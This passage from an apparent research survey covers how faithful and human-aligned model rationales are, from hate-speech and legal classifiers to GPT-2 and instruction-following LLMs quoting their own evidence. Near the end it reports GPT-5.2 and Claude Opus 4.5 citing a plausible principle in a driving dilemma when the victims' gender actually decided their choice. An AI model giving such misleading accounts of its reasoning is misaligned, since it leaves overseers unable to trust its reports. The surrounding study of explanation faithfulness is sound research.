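| Toxic posts that mention it, normal posts that don't | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.835 |

The second row comes closest to testing whether a model relies on group names, because a model that treats a group's name as hateful will rate harmless posts about the group as more hateful than real abuse of other people. Training on averaged highlights improved BERT's score here but lowered the recurrent network's from 0.662 to 0.636, although Mathew and colleagues write that the training improved all the bias scores.

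Eilertsen and colleagues raised token F1 to 0.651, far above the other two versions of BERT. But their model was worse than ordinary BERT at telling toxic posts about a community from normal ones, and its comprehensiveness was slightly lower, at 0.417. Closer agreement with people's marks did not reduce bias on every measure. Their training changed the one attention head that also supplied the rationale, so we may learn little about the rest of the network from the gain in agreement. The same may be true of the film review experiments that trained only the last layer's attention.

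These scores don't directly show which words a model uses. A direct test would be to delete or swap the group's name and check whether the prediction changes. Training on the highlights may not reduce a model's reliance on group names, because it teaches the model to give weight to words that name groups, at least in toxic posts. Workers most often highlighted slurs against particular groups in hateful posts, and "white" was among the three words they highlighted most in offensive posts.

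### Keeping the disagreement as weights

A majority vote discards some of what annotators marked. One post in *Disagreeing Rationales* attacks supporters of immigration. Two annotators called it hate speech and one called it offensive, and their highlights differed too:

| Words | Annotators who marked them | Majority rationale | Graded weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "immigration", "islamic", "progressives", "globalists" | 3 | in | 1.00 |
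| "illegal", "liberal" | 2 | in | 0.67 |
| "culture", "refugees", "idiot" | 1 | out | 0.33 |

A model that marked the same eight words as the annotator who chose "offensive" would find five of the six majority words and add three others. Its token F1 would be only 0.71, even though it agreed perfectly with a real person. The realistic maximum score again depends on how well people agree with each other.

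*Disagreeing Rationales* calls the majority version a hard rationale and the graded version a soft one. Labels can be soft too, so this post's label is 67% hate speech and 33% offensive. The paper tries three other training targets: every word that any annotator marked, randomly sampled words, and the whole text.

Graded weights don't fit the usual deletion tests, which either delete a word or keep it. The soft versions weaken each word instead. A model represents a word as a list of numbers, its vector, and the test multiplies the vector by a factor that depends on the word's weight r in the model's rationale:

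soft comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence with each vector multiplied by 1 − r

soft sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence with each vector multiplied by r

For example, suppose a simple classifier gives a review 3 points toward "negative" for "dreadful", 1 point for "drags" and none for other words. It turns a total of s points into a confidence of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), so 4 points give 0.98. Multiplying a word's vector by 0.1 leaves a tenth of its points. Two methods both choose "dreadful" and "drags" as the rationale but weight them differently:

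| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for "dreadful" and "drags" | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.9 |
| Points left after weakening the rationale | 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.7 = 1.0 | 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.2 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.98 − 0.73 = 0.25 | 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08 |
| Points left after weakening the other words | 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 = 3.0 | 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03 | 0.98 − 0.86 = 0.12 |

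The ordinary tests can't distinguish the methods, because deleting both words leaves a confidence of 0.50 either way. Method A scores better on the soft tests because it gives more weight to the word that matters more.

The idea comes from *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, which blanks out random parts of each vector instead of shrinking the whole vector. One aim was to keep the altered text closer to what the model saw in training, although the model didn't see words at 30% strength in training either. The paper also measured how often each test ranked a real importance method above random scores. The soft tests did so more often than the ordinary ones, but still only about half the time. Soft comprehensiveness did so 53% of the time, against 39% for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency 46%, against 35%.

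### How the ranking changes

*Disagreeing Rationales* tested BERT on HateXplain and a Portuguese version of BERT on 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. It compared two ways of training on highlights, masked rationale prediction (MRP) and Eilertsen and colleagues' supervised rational attention (SRA). In MRP, the model first learns to guess which words people highlighted, given the answers for some words, and then learns to classify. The table shows four of the ten versions tested on HateXplain.

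| Training | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness, ordinary | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, ordinary | Sufficiency, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP, majority highlights | 0.504 | 0.479 | 0.652 | 0.067 | 0.145 |
| MRP, graded highlights | 0.373 | 0.260 | 0.475 | 0.293 | 0.092 |
| SRA, majority highlights | 0.651 | 0.417 | 0.442 | −0.013 | 0.283 |
| SRA, graded highlights | 0.681 | 0.406 | 0.386 | −0.033 | 0.334 |

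MRP with graded highlights had the worst ordinary sufficiency of all ten versions and the best soft sufficiency. Across the versions, ordinary and soft sufficiency were negatively correlated (−0.46). For comprehensiveness, the correlation between the two forms was 0.41 on the English posts and 0.01 on the Portuguese comments. Researchers who report only one form may therefore choose different models depending on which one they report.

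The ranking for classification changed too. MRP with majority highlights predicted the majority label most accurately, at 70.4%. A version of SRA trained on graded labels and highlights reached 68.7%, but its probabilities were closest to the split of the annotators' votes.

The paper's results only partly support its conclusion that both kinds of score favor softer representations. On the Portuguese comments, where annotators agreed more (an alpha of 0.62 for highlights), SRA with majority highlights scored 0.716 for phrase overlap with people, and no version trained on graded highlights exceeded 0.465. On the English posts, the best phrase overlap, 0.557, came from a version of SRA trained on randomly sampled words, which is hard to explain if the score measures how well a model has learned people's evidence. The experiments also used a single random seed, so small gaps may be noise, and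 all the model rationales were attention weights, which are often unfaithful.

Five people then rated the rationales of the best-graded model on 40 English posts. They mostly agreed about a post full of explicit abuse, but their plausibility ratings for a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5. The joke depends on what readers infer, so no single word in it is clearly the evidence.

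### Showing the extracted words to lawyers

Researchers could try to avoid such disagreement about court cases by asking specialists. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* examines classifiers that use the facts of a European Court of Human Rights case to predict whether the court found a violation.

The researchers first had to correct the labels. In one widely used dataset, only 1,143 of the 5,263 "no violation" labels were correct. The court had declared most of the other cases inadmissible without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. The researchers collected 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without from the court's database, then trained a legal version of BERT on equal numbers of each. The model reached an F1 of 0.77.

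They extracted rationales with MaRC, the method that blends words with filler, and with ISR (instance-specific rationale extraction). For each case, ISR tries several importance methods and rationale lengths and keeps the rationale whose removal changes the model's prediction most. They set ISR to return many connected snippets of at least five tokens. In the table, both deletion scores are normalized as in Carton and colleagues' work, so higher is better. The last column is the classifier's F1 when it reads only the extracted words.

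| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 on extracted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

MaRC has the best deletion scores by a wide margin. ISR does well only on comprehensiveness, which is close to the quantity it maximizes.

Two legal experts then worked on ten cases, five about the right to a fair trial and five about private and family life. Expert A read the facts, knowing that the court had found a violation, and highlighted the evidence for it. Expert B, who did not know the cases, saw only the words highlighted by Expert A, MaRC and ISR. For each set, Expert B judged whether the words together supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to conclude that one occurred.

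ISR's words failed on both questions in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed on both in seven. Many of the snippets were fragments such as "stated that, based". The paper prints all 25 snippets that ISR extracted from one case about a Moscow flat. Every one contains a full stop, and 14 contain a paragraph number. Expert B called them random words. Expert A had picked whole sentences and paragraphs that kept the order of events, which matters in fair-trial cases because overlong proceedings can be a violation.

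The paper concludes that the model's reasons differ sharply from those of lawyers. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the extracted text is useless to lawyers. ISR's snippets were little better than random words on sufficiency, so they may not be the model's reasons. MaRC's deletion scores are much better, but the classifier reached an F1 of only 0.58 on the words MaRC selected, against 0.77 on the full text. In the ROAR test, which retrains the classifier after removing the highest-ranked words, ISR did better than MaRC and attention did best.

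The sample is also small, at ten cases, which the researchers attribute to cost. They tried replacing Expert B with three open-weight language models, but the highest agreement with the expert was a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.71).

### Experts disagree too

One expert's annotations also can't show whether another expert would mark the same evidence. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two specialists in human-rights law, one of them a former lawyer at the court, to highlight the relevant facts in 40 cases. Many cases involved several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, so the experts marked 76 case-article pairs. They also predicted each outcome themselves, so that neither had to justify a verdict they disagreed with.

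Agreement between the experts, measured by kappa, averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. It was lowest for complaints that the court's database had omitted, where the mean was 0.09, compared with 0.28 for other complaints. The experts also agreed less on the right to a fair trial, which has many parts, because nobody had told them which part the applicant was relying on. Some of the disagreement therefore came from an underspecified question rather than different legal opinions. Long, detailed accounts of the facts also lowered agreement.

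On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, six classifiers had a kappa of about 0.12 with one expert and 0.09 with the other, but the two experts had a kappa of only 0.24 with each other. Versions of the classifiers that were also given the text of the relevant article predicted outcomes better, with a micro F1 of about 74 instead of 66, but their agreement with the experts hardly changed.

People from different social groups can also disagree about the evidence. For *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) recruited 744 people in six groups, defined by two age ranges and three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and white). The participants chose labels for sentiment and common-sense questions and marked their evidence. Even when all six groups chose the same label for a text, they marked different words, and the marks of young Black participants generally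 matched those of the other groups least.

Jakobsen and colleagues then compared these marks with rationales extracted from 16 models. The models generally agreed best with older and white participants, especially on sentiment, and a model's accuracy for a group did not predict how well its evidence matched that group's. Token F1 averaged 0.29, and the best- and worst-matched groups were only about 0.05 apart. Each group supplied only one annotation per text. The study also included no deletion tests, so its results show whose marks the extracted words resemble but not whether the models relied on those words.

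### Whose evidence should count?

Using the majority's words as the standard filters out individual annotators' mistakes, gives every model the same target and loses little when annotators agree. It suits a platform that applies one written policy to everyone. But it counts a model as wrong when its evidence matches only a minority's, however reasonable that minority is. Eilertsen and colleagues' rule also doesn't require a strict majority, because a word counts if at least half of the annotators who highlighted the post marked it. Some HateXplain posts have only two sets of highlights, so their "majority" rationale contains every word that either person marked.

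If disagreement is information, the standard should preserve it and give partial credit to a model that matches some people. This suits the sexist joke, where readers differ for good reasons. However, a weight of 0.33 may reflect a careless click as easily as a considered minority view. Averaging can also mix evidence for different decisions. The only annotator to mark "idiot" in the post about immigration had chosen "offensive", and the word is good evidence for that label but poor evidence of hate speech. Keeping each person's marks separate avoids both problems. A researcher can then show whose evidence the model's most resembles, either by reporting its agreement with each annotator, such as 0.9 with one and 0.6 with another, or by breaking the scores down by group, as Jakobsen and colleagues did.

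The case for counting only experts' judgments of the evidence is strongest in law, where a layperson may not know that a delay of several years can be a violation in itself. If only experts count, a model can't be faulted for relying on different evidence than ordinary readers would. But experts can disagree with each other, and expertise then doesn't determine which of them a model should match. For hate speech, it is also unclear who the experts are, since moderators know the rules but members of the targeted group may recognize insults that others miss.

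Experts may be more reliable at rejecting evidence than at choosing it. In an earlier round of the study on court cases, four legal experts judged snippets and decided by majority vote that 13 of MaRC's 159 and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. Xu and colleagues' experts, who had to find the evidence themselves, had an agreement score of 0.24, though the comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differ.

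The choice of standard matters only for words that some people marked and others didn't. If deletion shows that a classifier relies on paragraph numbers, which no annotator would mark, that evidence is wrong by all of these standards. If it relies on "refugees" in the post about immigration, the majority standard counts that as an error, and the graded standard gives it a third of the credit. Under the expert standard, the result depends on which expert the researchers asked.

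## Language models: the words they use and the words they say they use

The classifiers in the earlier sections chose among a few labels, but a language model writes text one token at a time. It predicts each token from everything before it, so each word it writes can have its own rationale. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) extracted such rationales from GPT-2 in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*. When the model continues "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the" with "constitutionality", the rationale is "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", which are enough for the prediction without "on Tuesday".

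A select-then-predict model is impractical here. A language model builds an internal representation of each word and reuses it in all its later predictions. Suppose the rationale for word 40 includes word 30, and the representation of word 30 draws on word 12. Word 12 then influences the prediction from outside the rationale. Preventing this would require separate representations for every prediction, which is too slow for long texts. Vafa and colleagues therefore took a trained model and looked for the smallest set of earlier words that keeps its top choice:

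minimize |S| subject to top choice given S = top choice given the full context

Here S is a set of earlier words and |S| is their number. There are too many possible sets to check them all.

### Adding words until the prediction appears

Input reduction starts with the full text and deletes words. Greedy rationalization, the method of Vafa and colleagues, starts with nothing and adds them:

1. Start with an empty rationale.
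2. Try each remaining word and record how probable the target word becomes.
3. Keep the word that raises this probability most.
4. Stop if the target word is now the model's top choice. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In one illustration, the target is "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.13 for "hungry", 0.04 for "The" and 0.03 for "and", so the method adds "loud". The method needs only the model's probabilities, and it is fast because most of the inputs it tries are short.

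The method stops as soon as the target word ranks first, so the model may give the word a much lower probability than it did with the full text. It also finds only one sufficient set and leaves out repeated evidence. It has trouble finding pairs like "sits" and "laying" in the sentences about the couch, because neither word helps much without the other.

Short fragments are out-of-distribution inputs for an ordinary language model. If GPT-2 sees only the word "the", anywhere but in first position, its top choice for the next word is another "the". Vafa and colleagues corrected this by training GPT-2 a little further on texts with random words missing:

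maximize the average over random subsets S of Σ log f(word t | words of S before t)

The sum is over all positions t in the text, and f is the model's probability. This applies the idea of training a classifier on masked texts to models that generate text from left to right.

An artificial language of zeros and ones shows why the extra training on incomplete sequences matters. Each sequence has 17 random digits, an equals sign, and then whichever digit was more common. If only three of the random digits are visible and all are 1, the last digit has about a 79% chance of being 1. A model trained only on complete sequences didn't capture this uncertainty, although it predicted complete sequences as well as the model trained with missing digits. The extra training didn't make GPT-2 worse at predicting ordinary text, but the rationales describe the retrained model, not the original.

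### A test with a planted distraction

Vafa and colleagues wrote prompts in which one early word determines the last word, so that they could check the rationales against a known answer. In one prompt, a traveler's flight lands in Japan, a sentence in brackets mentions a bad dream about a grandmother, and the text ends "I was staying in the capital,". GPT-2 continues with "Tokyo" whether or not the bracketed sentence is there, so a good rationale should contain "Japan" and nothing from the brackets.

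The other methods in the comparison ranked the words by attention or gradients and added them in that order until the model made the same prediction. Nearly every rationale from every method contained the key word, so the methods differed in how many other words they included. The last two columns of the table come from a separate comparison with human rationales.

| Method | Tokens in rationale, distractor test | Rationales free of distractor words | Tokens in rationale, story passages | Agreement with people, story passages (token F1) |
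|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rationalization | 7.1 | 43% | 17.9 | 0.35 |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2% | 48.7 | 0.28 |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 13% | 54.6 | 0.25 |
| Gradient norms | 22.5 | 6% | 60.2 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% | 62.8 | 0.21 |

On 40 prompts short enough to search exhaustively, the greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times as long as the shortest possible ones. But more than half of all the greedy rationales included a word from the irrelevant sentence. GPT-2 may use such words to identify the kind of text it is continuing, or the greedy method may have added them before it found the right combination.

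Another test used translation. The researchers joined two unrelated German sentences and their English translations, so no word in one translation should depend on the other pair. Greedy rationales averaged 0.12 words from the wrong German sentence, compared with 0.40 for gradient norms and 6.25 for the weakest method. However, a slightly larger share of greedy rationales contained at least one such word (9%, against 6% for gradient norms).

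### Human rationales from a guessing game

Nobody had marked which words in a text are evidence for the next one, so Vafa and colleagues collected human rationales themselves. They used 107 passages from Lambada, a set of story excerpts chosen so that people need the wider context to guess the last word. One person read the whole passage and ranked its words by how much they would help someone guess the last word. A second person saw the words one at a time in that order and guessed the last word after each. The words shown before the right guess became the human rationale.

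Unlike with highlighting, a second person has shown that the marked words are enough, at least for that person. Two sets of people annotated 15% of the passages, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.63.

Greedy rationales agreed best with the human rationales, with a token F1 of 0.35. The comparison favors the greedy method in two ways. First, the greedy method adds words until the answer appears, as the guessing game does. Second, the attention and gradient methods had to keep adding words until the model's prediction was right, which made their rationales long and lowered their precision. When each method could choose only five tokens, attention averaged over all layers agreed with people better than the greedy method did.

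### Asking a model to quote its evidence

Newer language models follow instructions, so a user can ask one which words of a text led to its answer. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compares the words models give when asked with the words identified using attention and gradients. It uses five models and three tasks with human rationales: e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios. In MedicalBios, the model identifies a person's medical profession from a short biography.

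The two versions of the paper reach opposite conclusions about agreement with people. The first, from June 2024, reported that quoted words matched human rationales better than attention and gradients did. The revised version, from October 2024, concludes that attention and gradients generally match better, especially after the models have had further training on the task. Because the ranking reversed between drafts, it probably depends on details such as the wording of the prompt. Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have produced better quotations.

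To measure how much the chosen words influenced the model, they masked those words and counted how often the predicted label changed, which they call the flip rate. The table gives flip rates in percent for the three open models, in the two settings where the test was most informative. "Gradients" is the simpler of the two gradient methods.

| Words masked | e-SNLI, after training: Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | MedicalBios, before training: Mistral | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
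|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted by the model | 16.3 | 33.0 | 22.3 | 19.3 | 20.6 | 36.9 |
| Highest attention | 43.7 | 31.3 | 29.7 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 21.6 |
| Highest gradients | 50.0 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 30.3 | 37.4 | 27.0 |
| Random | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.3 | 5.5 | 15.9 | 4.5 |
| Marked by people | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.0 | 44.0 | 50.5 | 40.5 |
| All words | 68.7 | 57.3 | 81.3 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 67.6 |

On the sentence pairs, masking the words that Mistral and Llama 3 had quoted changed their predictions less often than masking random words. This may be partly because a model sometimes quotes too few words, or words that aren't in the text, which leaves less to mask. On the biographies, the quoted words had clearly more influence than random ones, and for Llama 3 they had more than the words chosen by attention or gradients.

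After further training, the best gradient method beat the quotations for every model and task. The words people had marked usually did better still. On the sentence pairs, they flipped about half of the predictions, so the words chosen by an annotator who had never seen the model were a better guide to its behavior than the words the model quoted. Fayyaz and colleagues write that the extraction methods consistently fall short of human rationales, but there are exceptions, such as Mistral on the biographies after training, where both gradient methods did slightly better than the human marks.

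In Shen's experiment with clinical trial plans, the passages newer models quoted also had only a modest influence on the models' predictions of whether a trial would finish.

### When the label never changes

Before the extra training, the test gave almost no information on e-SNLI. Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 classified 31% to 38% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing among three labels. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for more than 80% of the pairs. When Fayyaz and colleagues masked every word, Mistral and Llama 2 never changed their answers.

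In such a case, every method gets a flip rate near zero. Masking the words Mistral quoted changed 1.0% of its labels, compared with 0.7% for words marked by people and 0.3% for random words. These numbers can't show that the quotation was unfaithful, because no set of words could have passed the test. If the model's answer doesn't depend on the text at all, the accurate rationale is empty, and any words the model quotes are wrong.

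A label can also flip for reasons other than lost evidence. On FEVER before training, masking random words changed 12.2% of Mistral's labels, but masking all the words changed only 1.7%. Masking all the words removes at least as much evidence as masking some of them, so many of the flips under random masking must be reactions to the damaged text.

On the sentence pairs, Llama 3 changed its label 79% of the time when every word was masked, so it responded to the text, or at least to its absence. Masking the words it had quoted changed 15.3% of its labels, while masking random words changed 18.0%.

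Researchers could detect the problem before comparing methods by first masking the entire text, as Carton and colleagues do to compute the null difference. Measuring the label's probability would also help, because it can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the predicted label.

Fayyaz and colleagues instead trained the open models on each task, which reduced the bias toward one label. Over ten rounds of training, flip rates on e-SNLI rose along with accuracy (correlations between 0.53 and 0.68). On the biographies, where the models had started at 83% to 90% accuracy, the correlations were negative, between −0.60 and −0.91. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that further training taught the models more cues, so they could give the same answer from the unmasked words. Again, these results describe the trained models, not the ones people can download.

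### Why a quotation can match without having guided the answer

Suppose a language model, like the classifier in the first section, labels the invented review negative because of the word "Friday". If it is then asked to quote its evidence, it produces words from the review that would justify the label. "Drags" and "dreadful" are the obvious choices, and the model needs only to understand reviews to pick them. The quotation would match the words a person would mark, but it would leave out the word that led to the label.

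*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) bases the claim in its title on the fact that a model's explanation comes from another run of the model. LIME's scores, in contrast, come from measurements of the model's behavior. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes a plausible explanation from one that tracks the source of a decision. It adds that people, too, can give convincing reasons for a choice even when an experimenter has secretly manipulated its outcome.

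When a language model quotes its evidence before answering, it still has access to the whole text when it answers, so the quotation is not a rationale in the select-then-predict sense. Testing whether the quoted words are sufficient requires running the model again on those words alone.

A second run can still be accurate, because the same network produces both the answer and the quotation, and a habit that shaped the answer may shape the quotation too. A model that has learned to treat "dreadful" as strong evidence is likely to use the word and to quote it. Llama 3's quotations from the biographies suggest that this sometimes happens, but only a test can show whether it happened in a particular case.

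### Editing the text to change the answer

A model can also be asked to identify the words it relies on by editing them. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had a model label a text, edit it as little as possible so that the label would change, and then label the edited text. They counted an edit as faithful if the model's label did change. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on ERASER's film reviews and sentence pairs.

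To measure agreement with people, they calculate the share of edits that fall on words people had marked:

precision = edits inside the human rationale / all edits

If the model changes "drags" to "races", "dreadful" to "superb" and "Friday" to "Sunday", and a person marked only "drags" and "dreadful", the precision is 2/3.

Larger models did better on both the share of labels that changed and precision, which had correlations with model size of 0.87 and 0.78. Each doubling in size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points in successful edits. Size was much less related to how close the edited text stayed to the original.

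Kalyvas and colleagues also tried different prompts. Keeping the labeling and editing in one conversation gave the most successful edits in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. When the model had to name the key evidence before editing it, the edits were smaller and overlapped more with human rationales, but they changed the model's label less often. Asking for evidence seems to have steered the model toward words that look like evidence. A researcher who measured only this overlap would have chosen the prompt that described the model less accurately.

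A successful edit is weaker evidence about the original decision than a successful deletion. Replacing "dreadful" with "superb" puts strong new evidence into the review, so a classifier that had relied on "Friday" might change its label anyway. The edit shows that the model responds to "superb", not that "dreadful" produced the first answer. Deleting "dreadful" without replacing it would test that, but would leave a stranger text. The correlation between model size and human-like edits may arise simply because larger models understand both the reviews and the instructions better.

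### Predicting the model's other answers

Deletion tests suit explanations made of input words. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares these explanations with other kinds by measuring how much an explanation of one answer helps to predict the model's next answer. For each of 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage, GPT-5 mini saw the passage, both questions and a smaller model's answer to the first, and guessed the smaller model's answer to the second. It then guessed again with an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct guesses.

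| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 (8B) | Mistral (7B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important token, by deletion-style scores | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence, by the same scores | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The model's justification, written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

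Single words hardly helped, even though the scores had identified them as the most influential. A word the model used can do little to help an observer predict what the model will do with another question. Rewriting the important words and sentences as fluent prose didn't help much either, adding about 2 points.

Llama 3's step-by-step reasoning improved guesses about the model's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved guesses about the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from what the reasoning revealed about the passage and the questions, not from anything particular to Llama 3.

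Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied a similar test to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The inputs were short profiles, such as a patient's age, chest pain and blood pressure, and the models had to decide, for example, whether the patient had heart disease. The second question changed at most two features of the profile. Because every input is a list of named features, an explanation that mentions age makes a claim that the model's next answer can contradict. Five other models guessed the answers with and without the explanation, and the score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

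gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. The 18 models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained some information about its behavior. Explanations from a different model that gave the same answer were less useful, even when that model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Another reading is that a model that considers age important will both mention it and use it, without having observed its own decision. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to predict the model's behavior.

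Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five guessers got the next answer wrong. In one driving dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The swap shows that the victims' gender determined its choice, even though the principle it cited was plausible. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in this dilemma.

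These results only partly agree with Kalyvas and colleagues' findings on model size. In Mayne and colleagues' data, explanations improved with size across the open Qwen 3 models and tended to do so in Gemma 3, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Size may help only up to a modest level of ability.

### Reasoning in free text

*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that free-text explanations can help people decide what to do, even when their faithfulness is doubtful. Researchers can't compare these explanations word by word with the words a person marks as evidence, or delete them from the input. They can run a deletion test on step-by-step reasoning, though, because the model reads its earlier sentences as it writes the next one. They remove a sentence and see whether the model continues differently. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph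 and Goldberg (2025) did this with the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on school mathematics problems. They then asked 80 people to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed a later sentence. Across 50 questions, participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right 40% of the time. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning (37.8%) than on Qwen3's (20.9%).

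In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." One of the four options states the length of a sprint, but removing it did not change the later sentence. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model went on to plan what it should find first. This is partly because the problem itself also gives the length of a sprint, so the model could still read it there. The test also counts a change in the next sentence as influence, whether or not the final answer would have changed. The readers may therefore have been right that the model needed the length of a sprint, and wrong only about which sentence's removal would change its next words. Someone who reads the text as a record of how the model got from one step to the next would still be misled.
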